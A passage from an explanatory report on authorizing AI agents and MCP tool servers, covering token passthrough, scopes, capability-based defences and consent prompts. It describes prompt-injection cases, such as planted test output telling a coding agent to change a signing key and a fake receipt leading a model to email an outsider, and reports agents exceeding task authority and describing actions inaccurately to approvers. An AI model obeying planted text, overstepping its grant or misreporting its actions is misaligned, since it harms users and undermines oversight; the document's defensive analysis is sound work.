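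Small implementation mistakes can reintroduce the vulnerability. If the proxy remembers approvals in a cookie, the cookie must refer to a specific client ID, because recording only that "the user has consented" would repeat the original error. The proxy must also create a random value for each request and check it when the browser returns from the file store. It must not set the cookie that holds this value until Ana approves, otherwise an attacker could build a link that bypasses the approval page. Other websites must not be able to embed the page invisibly, or they could trick Ana into clicking "approve".

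Even a correct implementation only replaces a silent theft with a consent prompt that Ana may wrongly approve, since the attacker chooses the client's name. Dynamic registration is deprecated, and one of the four conditions will disappear as proxies stop supporting it. The binding text of the Model Context Protocol requires a proxy with a fixed ID to obtain consent for each dynamically registered client. A proxy that accepts client metadata documents from any domain has the same reason to ask for consent, because strangers can publish these documents for their own clients.

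### Token passthrough

A tool server that sits in front of another service can avoid the second authorization by forwarding whatever token the AI client sent. This is token passthrough, and the specification forbids it. The tool server must instead obtain a separate token from the other service's authorization server.

Suppose Ana's code repository has a tool server in front of an older programming interface (API), and the tool server forwards every token without reading it. The API's developers may assume that the tool server has already checked each request, while the tool server's developers leave the check to the API. If neither checks, a thief with a token for another service may be able to extract code through the tool server.

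Passthrough also weakens limits and records. A client whose token works directly at the API can bypass any restriction the tool server places on requests, such as an hourly cap. The tool server may be unable to read tokens that another system issued, and then it can't distinguish Ana's coding agent from her chat assistant. The API's log may attribute the requests to the wrong program. With a separate token at each stage, each service can identify its immediate caller.

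Some developers consider the protocol's rejection of token passthrough too burdensome. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) calls it dogmatic and points to a proposal, supported by sixteen developers, to let clients pass tokens directly. It also quotes a collaborator on the protocol who found an OAuth-based server "a bit too heavy" and expected companies to struggle with the extra layer. The difficulty is real, given how many remote servers still use static keys. A company that runs both the tool server and the API could also make sure that one of them checks every token. But the protocol also has to cover servers and APIs whose operators don't know each other and so can't rely on each other to check.

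### Prompt injection

In the proxy attack the attacker ends up with a token. Prompt injection doesn't require one, because the misled assistant uses its own.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can reliably prevent this because databases let them mark which parts of a query are data and never execute those parts. A language model has no equivalent safeguard because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what a misled system can do, since they may never be able to prevent the confusion.

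A vulnerability in the AI code editor Cursor (CVE-2025-54135, nicknamed CurXecute) shows how little authority an attacker may need. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) reports that injected text could cause an MCP configuration file to be created, and that this led to the attacker's code running on the user's computer. Such a file tells an editor which tool servers to start, so being able to write it was enough to run programs. Tymshare's compiler failed in a similar way. It had a reasonable permission to write in a directory, but the permission became unsafe when someone else could choose the file.

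Many agents have no check that would catch this. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the values in a call are permitted. The "capability gates" of the title are these restrictions on tools, and have little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense. If an agent may issue refunds, the toolkit will accept any correctly formatted account number. In a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a scripted call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account.

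The same paper reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when a planted instruction presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60% for twelve cheaper models and 19% for fifteen flagship models. The test blocked every harmful action, so these rates measure attempts rather than successful attacks. Individual rates ranged from 0% for one flagship model to 100% for two of the cheaper ones. A model that resisted a crude instruction could still fail when the attacker made the request look useful, and one model's rate rose from 28% to 100% this way. Ana's exposure therefore depends heavily on which model her client runs, and she may not know which one it is.

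Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with a policy that the operator wrote and that the model cannot change. It denied all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. In a further test, an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal and tried again, and ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the tool's own designer, and an earlier version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number". The method works better when the operator can list the permitted recipients in advance, as a shop can with the one account that should receive its income. It suits Ana's email less well, because she cannot list in advance everyone her assistant might reasonably write to.

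### How far capabilities help

Bouras and colleagues tested a capability-based defence for coding agents. In their opening example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. A planted file makes the tests print an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new value, supplied by the attacker, to put in the source code. An agent that can both run tests and edit code may well make the change, and no list of forbidden files would prevent it, because the task requires editing source code.

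CapScope limits the agents' permissions instead of trying to recognise the malicious notice. Before any agent reads the contents of a file, a separate model call predicts which permissions the task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary program code turns this prediction into a fixed limit. Each agent then receives its own set of capabilities within that limit, and the system stores these capabilities where the model cannot alter them.

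A capability here is a pair

c = (e, φ)

where e is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that accepts or rejects the details of a call. The capability to write inside the folder src, for example, accepts a call only if the action is a write and the file lies in src. An agent can give a helper a capability c′ = (e, φ′) only if

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every possible a

so that everything the helper's test accepts, the original test accepts too. Permission to write in src can shrink to permission to write one file in it, but can never grow. In the example, the helper that runs the tests has no capability to write source code. It reads the false notice, and may even try to obey it, but CapScope blocks the edit.

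The experiment used five Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of places, such as documentation, source comments and test output. Each combination ran three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs. The harmful action went ahead in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under each of the other sets of rules. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 for the others, so the protection had little effect on task completion. Five tasks in one language are a narrow sample, but the difference in harmful actions is far too large to be due to chance.

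Alternative policies that applied to the whole task still let the harmful action through in at least 33 runs. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from giving each agent separate authority, which Miller and colleagues considered a major advantage of capabilities over lists. CapScope isn't a full object-capability system, as its designers acknowledge. The model still refers to files by name, and the system checks the name against the agent's permissions.

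As a complementary protection, Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping an agent's keys in a separate module, which they call a wallet, that signs requests for the agent. The model would never see a key, so planted instructions could not make it reveal one. They concede that this reduces the risk of theft without eliminating it. As with key-bound tokens, a misled agent could still ask the wallet to sign a harmful request.

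The harder limit arises when one agent has access to both a secret and a channel to the outside. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. If Alice may read a file and talk to Bob, Bob can learn the file's contents whenever Alice chooses to tell him, even though he has no permission to open it.

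Suppose Ana's chat assistant is in Alice's place, with one capability to read a confidential price list that Ana wants summarised and another to send email. Both are as narrow as the work allows. A stranger sends a message asking for "the latest prices", worded to look like part of Ana's task. The stranger has no capability to the file and, under Hardy's rules, no way to refer to it. But the stranger can describe it in English, and the model can match the description to a capability it already has. The phrase "the latest prices" then has the same role as the name BILL at Tymshare. Capabilities had removed the need for the deputy to interpret names, but a language model reintroduces it. Miller and colleagues gave a similar warning that a program which tries every key on its ring can still become a confused deputy, even if it can tell the keys apart. CapScope has the same limit, because a permitted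 read followed by a permitted write can still move data.

Ana could make sure that no agent has both the secret and the channel while it reads a stranger's words. David C relays a similar rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The assistant would then lose access to the price list whenever it opened the stranger's email, but it would also be unable to tell a real customer what something costs.

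Restricting whom the assistant can write to gives only limited protection. If Ana lets it reply only to people who have written to her, the attacker can become an allowed recipient by writing to her. A fixed list of recipients would keep the prices from strangers, but it would also exclude new customers. Doing better requires the system to track where information came from and restrict where it can go, which is the aim of information-flow control.

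## What a grant permits

Ana wants to let her scheduler move her meetings next week but not invite outsiders. The calendar can enforce only the limits that her grant can express, and most grants can express very few of these.

### One permission in three formats

The coarsest format is a scope string. Google Calendar has one called

`calendar.events.owned`

which covers events on the calendars that a user owns. It lets the scheduler move Ana's meetings, but also create and delete them, in any week, and invite anyone. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted 17 scopes for Google Calendar's 37 methods (the operations a program can call), and none of the 17 refers to dates or guests. Google couldn't fix this with an extra "no outsiders" scope, because a scope can only add permissions, not take away what another scope allows. It would need a separate scope for every combination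 of limits that some user might want. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, illustrate the same gap with a payment: OAuth grants "transfer", although the user's task implies only "transfer $100 to Bob".

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023 (RFC 9396), let a client send a structured object as well as, or instead of, scopes:

```
{
  "type": "calendar_change",
  "actions": ["move"],
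  "identifier": "ana-work",
  "earliest": "2026-12-07",
  "latest": "2026-12-11",
  "new_guests": "colleagues_only"
}
```

The standard defines `type`, `actions` and `identifier`. The other three fields are made up for this example. A real calendar's developers would have to define and enforce them, and decide whether the dates apply to a meeting's old time, its new time or both. Ana's whole sentence can now be expressed, but only at services that have defined such fields. An authorization server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise, so a scheduler that works with several calendars may need a different object for each. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification uses scopes and doesn't include RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on.

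The client also has to know what to ask for. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each tool server publish the scopes or authorization details that each of its operations requires. A client could then request only what its next operation needs. The published list would be guidance only, and the server would still check every request.

The finest of the three formats is a policy on the arguments of a tool call, which are the values the client fills in. This one follows the rule format of Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*:

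```
allow move_event when {
  calendar == "ana-work" and
  new_date in ["2026-12-07", "2026-12-08", "2026-12-09",
               "2026-12-10", "2026-12-11"]
}
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the scheduler can't use a separate tool to invite guests. But the policy can check only a call's arguments, which don't include the meeting's current date, so the scheduler could still move January's board meeting into next week. If the calendar has one general `update_event` tool, the policy must also restrict that tool's guest-list argument.

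The calendar also doesn't enforce this policy. A checker between the client and the tool does, but the token behind the checker still carries the whole scope. Any program that obtains the token and contacts the calendar directly can bypass the policy. Ana therefore needs both the narrowest scope available, which the calendar enforces, and a policy that restricts what her scheduler does within that scope.

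A grant can limit the resources an agent may use or the actions it may take. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) treats the two as distinct but closely connected. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that limits on resources, such as letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets, are more practical because nobody can list every action it might take. Resource limits would suit Ana's file store but help less with her calendar, where moving a meeting and inviting a stranger to it both change the same event.

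### Why scopes accumulate

The Model Context Protocol lets a client start with a few scopes and ask for more when it needs them, which the specification calls step-up authorization. Suppose Ana's chat assistant connects to her file store:

1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The file store refuses it and names the scope needed, `files:read`, which the assistant then requests.
2. A month later, Ana asks the assistant to save a summary. The file store refuses again, this time with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope `files:write`.
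3. The assistant combines the scopes it has requested before with the new one: {`files:read`} ∪ {`files:write`}.
4. It sends Ana back to the authorization server to approve the combined set, then retries the call with the new token.

If the refusal in step 1 doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. According to the specification, that list is meant to hold only the scopes needed for basic use, but if a server lists every scope it has, clients will request them all.

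The union in step 3 has a practical purpose. A tool server doesn't have to repeat a client's existing scopes when it asks for a new one, so an assistant that requested only `files:write` could lose the ability to read. But the rule works in one direction. If S₀ is the first set of scopes and S₁, S₂ and so on are the later ones, then

S₀ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ …

The specification's authorization rules include no instruction for a client to drop a scope it no longer uses. A client should request only the scopes its intended operations need, but the step-up rule doesn't require it to check whether it still needs its earlier ones. OAuth lets a client exchange its refresh token for a narrower access token, although the grant keeps its full scope and the client can request the wider token again. An authorization server may also issue fewer scopes than the client requested. Both are optional, so Ana's grant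 will probably keep its full scope until it expires or she revokes it.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the exposure this accumulation creates. It adds one unit for each permission an agent holds at a step that doesn't need it. In a task with three steps that each need a different permission, an agent that receives all three at the start scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An agent that gains them on demand and keeps them scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and one that gains them on demand but loses each after the step that needs it scores 0.

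Across twelve simulated workflows, agents that had every task permission from the start averaged 26 units of exposure, and agents that gained permissions on demand averaged 13. Asking on demand removed the exposure before first use, but permissions left over after their last use still accounted for 13 units in both cases.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on one email task. After the model had sent an approved message, it received a false delivery receipt that included an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model sent the second message in all nine runs in which the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three in which it had expired. Yu and colleagues specified exactly when each permission should end, whereas a real system would have to infer this. The experiment therefore shows how a leftover permission causes harm, but does not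 measure how often that happens.

A user can also keep a grant small by refusing part of it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, now lets the owner of a client mark some of its scopes (permissions) as optional, and users can deselect those when they give consent, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026). Cloudflare's main example was MCP servers, because agents request everything they might ever need. Other services already allowed partial consent but didn't let developers choose which scopes users could decline.

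Ana benefits only if the developer has marked the right scopes. If her scheduler's developer treats access to contacts as essential, she can't decline it without giving up the scheduler. Under MCP, a refusal also may not last. The step-up rule starts from the scopes the client previously *requested*, so the next request may include one she declined. Another passage in the specification refers to previously *granted* scopes, which would exclude the one she declined.

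### Deriving the limits from the task

Ana is unlikely to write a policy for every job she gives her clients. Researchers have built systems that derive the limits from the job itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and argues that tests should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

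MiniScope starts from a plan, which is a list of the calls an agent intends to make. It reads each service's documentation to find out which methods each scope allows. Many methods have several possible scopes: in Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 do. If M(s) is the set of methods that scope s allows, MiniScope looks for the set of scopes F that minimises

Σ |M(s)| over all s in F

while still allowing every call in the plan. It asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The agent never receives the user's real credentials, because MiniScope holds them and forwards only permitted calls.

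Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also gave language models the same plans and asked them to choose the scopes. Commercial models agreed with MiniScope 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more methods than MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 28–119% more. Because MiniScope's own answers were the standard, the comparison couldn't show a model doing better than MiniScope. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

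Their check of real products is more persuasive. Six of nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only functions for reading messages but requested permissions that also allowed it to modify and delete them. Those permissions covered 50 methods, while the scopes its functions needed covered 32.

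Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks it causes to fail. Its grants always cover the submitted plan, so it should rarely block ordinary work unless the user refuses. But it interrupts the user more often. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on the user's habits. It also doesn't check how a granted scope is used, so if Ana has let her assistant send email, MiniScope won't detect a planted instruction that changes the recipient.

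Progent can notice, because its rules cover arguments. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. Suppose Ana asks her chat assistant to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the assistant has read it, the model may propose a wider policy to cover the tasks. Progent then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

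A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A logic solver, not a language model, checks this condition. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even one that replaces one permitted recipient with another.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an undefended agent and 1.0% with Progent. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, though slightly fewer with some models. A simpler defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and caused more legitimate tasks to fail.

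These tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates depended on the language model's judgement in drafting and updating the policies. When a careful person reviewed the policies instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a careful reviewer would have fairly few to check.

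In OAuth today, the authorization server receives the client's request for access but not the user's instructions to the client. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a trusted intermediary pass the user's original request to the server. The server then uses a language model to check whether each tool the agent asks for fits that request.

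The ASTRA test set has 352 tools from twelve MCP servers and three synthetic tasks for each selection of tools. The test mixed requests for needed tools with requests for unneeded ones, and also used tasks from Toucan, a public collection. The alternative method compared tool descriptions by similarity of meaning. On tasks that needed one tool, it approved only 55% of the needed tools, while the language model approved 99%.

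The language model did much worse on longer tasks. It approved 82% of the needed tools when a task required two and 57% when it required three. Errors also add up over a task. If each approval is independent, the chance of getting all three tools is

0.57³ ≈ 0.19

so about four in five such tasks would lack something they need. El Helou and colleagues report a similar figure, a false negative rate of 0.78 on three-tool tasks. The same model approved 86% of the needed tools in Toucan's three-tool tasks, which tend to spell out each action. Ana's requests are likely to resemble the vaguer ones in ASTRA.

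El Helou and colleagues inferred the failures from refused tools without running the tasks. They also chose the unneeded tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose ones that sound plausible. Both they and Shi's group used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably refuse fewer needed tools, but the refusals would still compound across a task. Even if it granted each needed tool 95% of the time, about one in seven three-tool tasks would be missing at least one.

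### One task, several plans

MiniScope finds the smallest grant for the plan an assistant submits, which may not be the smallest grant that could complete the task. If Ana asks her chat assistant to report next month's commitments, it could read her calendar or search all her email for dates, and either plan may produce the report. MiniScope would find the narrowest scopes for whichever plan the assistant submitted, even if the other plan needed far less access.

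Agents don't reliably choose plans that use only the authority a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. One remedy is to show the agent the rules before it plans. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Prudentia that does this, so that the agent can prefer plans that require fewer approvals.

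Even a fixed plan may not have a single smallest grant. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their programming interfaces. Xu calls a grant minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only a proper subset of its operations. Several grants were minimal for 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones. These percentages don't measure how often this happens with the tasks people give their agents.

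In one of Xu's examples, a program that reads the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use either of two minimal grants. One allows 286 methods, including some that change data. The other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services. A cautious user might prefer either, depending on whether she fears damage or disclosure more. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would choose the first, which lets the program change data even though it only needs to read.

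Official risk ratings don't settle such choices either. For one Microsoft task, either of two permissions is enough. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft gives both the same privilege level. Xu also asked six frontier models to choose among grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of those decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which included the numbers of operations and writes. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

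### Letting a model write the limits

Zhu and colleagues don't want a language model to write the limits on an agent. A developer can tell the model to follow least privilege but can't guarantee that it will interpret the instruction correctly, and hostile text may also influence it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that in Progent, instructions planted in a tool's results could lead the model to loosen the policy. The paper also concedes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

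The agent's model still influences which permissions MiniScope requests, because that model writes the plan and the solver requests whatever the plan needs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to delete messages. The attack fails only if the user notices that she never asked for a deletion. Progent similarly depends on a person's response when its model proposes an expansion.

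The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the model has read when it writes a limit, and who can widen that limit later. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, a policy drafted from the user's request alone, with no later updates, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. In CapScope, Bouras and colleagues likewise fixed the limit before any agent had read a file's contents. But a fixed limit can't adapt when the task's requirements become clear only during the work, as with the colleague's emailed list.

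Training may improve the drafts. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to set limits for an agent's helpers. In a case study about a disputed land boundary, the trained model gave the image, survey and legal helpers narrower sets of tools and files than the untrained model did, and they still completed the task. One case doesn't show how often narrower limits would make a task fail.

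The evidence supports letting a model draft limits from the user's words, as long as it can't widen them by itself. A model could turn Ana's sentence into the calendar policy above before the scheduler opens any invitations. If an invitation was then for a meeting on 14 December, the scheduler would need her approval to add that date to the policy.

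## Who consents and what they see

When the scheduler asks to add 14 December to its policy, Ana's approval protects her only if she knows what she is approving. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant from an approval, which confirms one sensitive action or widens an existing grant. Ana usually makes a grant on a consent screen at the authorization server and gives approvals in prompts inside the client.

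A consent screen has to tell her which client is asking, which resource it wants, what it could do there and for how long. OAuth leaves the wording to the authorization server, so some screens let her check much more than others:

| What Ana needs to know | Vague wording | Wording she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which client? | "Scheduler" | "Scheduler, from scheduler.example" |
| Which resource? | "Your account" | "Your work calendar" |
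| Which actions? | "Manage events" | "Move events, but not delete them or invite anyone" |
| How long? | Nothing | "Until Friday 11 December" |

Precise wording on a consent screen helps only if it matches what the token permits. Google's `calendar.events.owned` scope also covers deletion and invitations, so a screen that mentioned only moving events would mislead the user. OAuth's standard request has no field for the length of a grant, so the screen can give an end date only if the authorization server sets one.

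### Twelve screens and the prompts after them

Each of Ana's twelve client-tool pairs needs its own grant, so she goes through twelve consent screens to connect them all. If each pair starts with read access and later needs one increase in access, the total rises to 24. After that, she should rarely see another consent screen.

Approving every write takes far more prompts. Suppose the coding agent makes 40 changes on a working day, and the scheduler and the chat assistant make ten each. Without any widening of scopes, the number of requests Ana has answered after d working days is

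12 + 60d

which comes to 312 after one week and 1,212 after four.

Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Claude and Codex also asked by default, though an AI model seemed to review some of their actions. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

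In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about eight seconds to decide on each of 18 simulated requests. At that pace, Ana would spend a bearable eight minutes a day on her 60 prompts, but it is doubtful that she would still be reading them by the afternoon.

### How much attention people pay

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed users before they installed an app. In an online survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25, 17% paid attention to the list. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. These users saw one list per app, whereas someone delegating to several AI clients might see dozens of prompts a day.

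According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. If 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, and so does one who refuses 30 at random. Anthropic says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans suggests people do engage with some requests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

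To count mistakes, someone has to know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a number Ana would reach before the end of each day.

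Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing such prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The artificial setting can't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the setting stayed the same throughout.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that how closely they watch an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as risk and trust. Ana may therefore approve a long run of actions because she is tired rather than because she wants them, and a system that learns her preferences from her past answers could learn the wrong ones.

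### Rules that answer in advance

A standing rule lets Ana answer many requests at once. Claude Code users already write such rules, many of them very broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share allowing any command at 5%, and the share allowing interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

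ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe, is an attempt at narrower rules. It sits between the AI client and its tool servers and describes each call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does. If φ describes a new call and φ′ describes something Ana has allowed, the call runs without a prompt only if

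φ ⊑ φ′

which means that it stays within what she allowed on all four counts. If she lets her chat assistant search one project folder, later searches there go ahead, but a search of her whole home folder brings up a new prompt.

Ana can also set exceptions that override every permission, such as never sending outsiders a file that isn't in the project folder. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one step to the next, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't get around the rule.

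In 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the permission. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of 291 such calls. Li and colleagues had 16 people try both ConLeash and an ordinary system of prompts. Participants chose ConLeash's limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as blanket ones in the ordinary system, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. But someone who mainly wants the prompts to stop may pick ConLeash's broadest option, and then its accuracy matters less.

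Yan tested rules about consequences, which people can set without knowing about tools. Some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They then supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Other participants either approved every action or relied on a model to decide which actions to ask about. None of the 113 participants had a professional software background.

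| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, more than any other group. The experiment doesn't show why they approved more.

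The difference between the rules group and the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. An action outside the task can still be wanted, since someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance.

In the model group, the model correctly referred all seven of these actions to the participants, who still approved nearly half. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that better-chosen prompts will solve the problem.

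Rules based on consequences therefore help mainly when Ana commits to a decision in advance. If she sets publishing to "never", nobody has to stay alert, but software must still work out which tools publish things. Yan's classifier missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, or 11% when it referred its least confident classifications to the user. Yan considers the classifier too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

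### Predicting or automating the answer

Software can also try to predict what Ana would say. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a predictor of people's decisions about sharing personal data with agents. The predictor combines a language model, which is given a user's earlier decisions, with a method that finds other users who decided similarly. It correctly predicted 85.1% of the 7,563 decisions collected from 181 people.

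People had agreed to share in 5,244 of those cases, so always predicting yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor did slightly worse for users with no history, at 66.9%, but reached 77.7% for users with one to four past requests.

The predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold. When it decided only the cases it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of decisions, so Ana would have to make the rest herself. The test used only "always" and "never" answers, and people who answer "just this once" are probably harder to predict.

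*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. No assistant was best in every context. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the effort of deciding, but the paper concluded that designs must allow for tired users. According to Yan, one of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, which didn't always suit later cases.

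In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It doesn't try to predict whether the user would approve the call. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans.

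In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison is incomplete.

Other tests give the classifier some support. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this result is mostly evidence about the models.

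The classifier suits Ana's repository better than her mail, because sending a price list to the wrong customer looks like ordinary work, while deleting a production database looks dangerous to almost anyone. Yan cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests on which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Michael and Roesner object that automatic reviewers give users little transparency or control. Anthropic does let users add actions that the classifier must always block, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

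### Who writes the request

A careful reader can still approve the wrong thing if the request is inaccurate, and in many systems the agent writes the request. A planted instruction that misleads Ana's chat assistant about what to do can also distort its description of the action it is about to take. Requests can also be inaccurate without an attacker. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants shared data 78.2% of the time when the agent wrongly presented it as necessary.

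Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, asked 15 current language models to approve or refuse an agent's requests. The models caught 30% of the attacks when the agent wrote the description of each request, and 98% when trusted software wrote it from the actual tool call. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email, but all 15 refused it when the software listed every recipient.

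The trusted description also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The results show that even an attentive approver cannot object to something the agent has left out. The tests did not measure how often Ana would notice the extra recipient, because no people took part.

The same work tests approval by phone, in a system called ASU. If Ana's chat assistant wants to send an email, the request goes through these steps:

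1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the call and stores a standardised description of it, Δ.
2. The gateway writes the approval card from Δ. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. Ana reads the card on her phone and approves. A passkey, which is a signing key kept on the phone, signs a message tied to the fingerprint h = SHA-256(Δ).
4. The gateway carries out only the stored call.

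If the assistant changes the recipient after she approves, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gateway doesn't send the email. European payment rules similarly tie a payer's approval to the amount and the payee. Many agent systems lack this protection. Of the eight agent runtimes (the software that runs an agent) that Kodathala and colleagues could check, four let something alter the action after the user had approved it.

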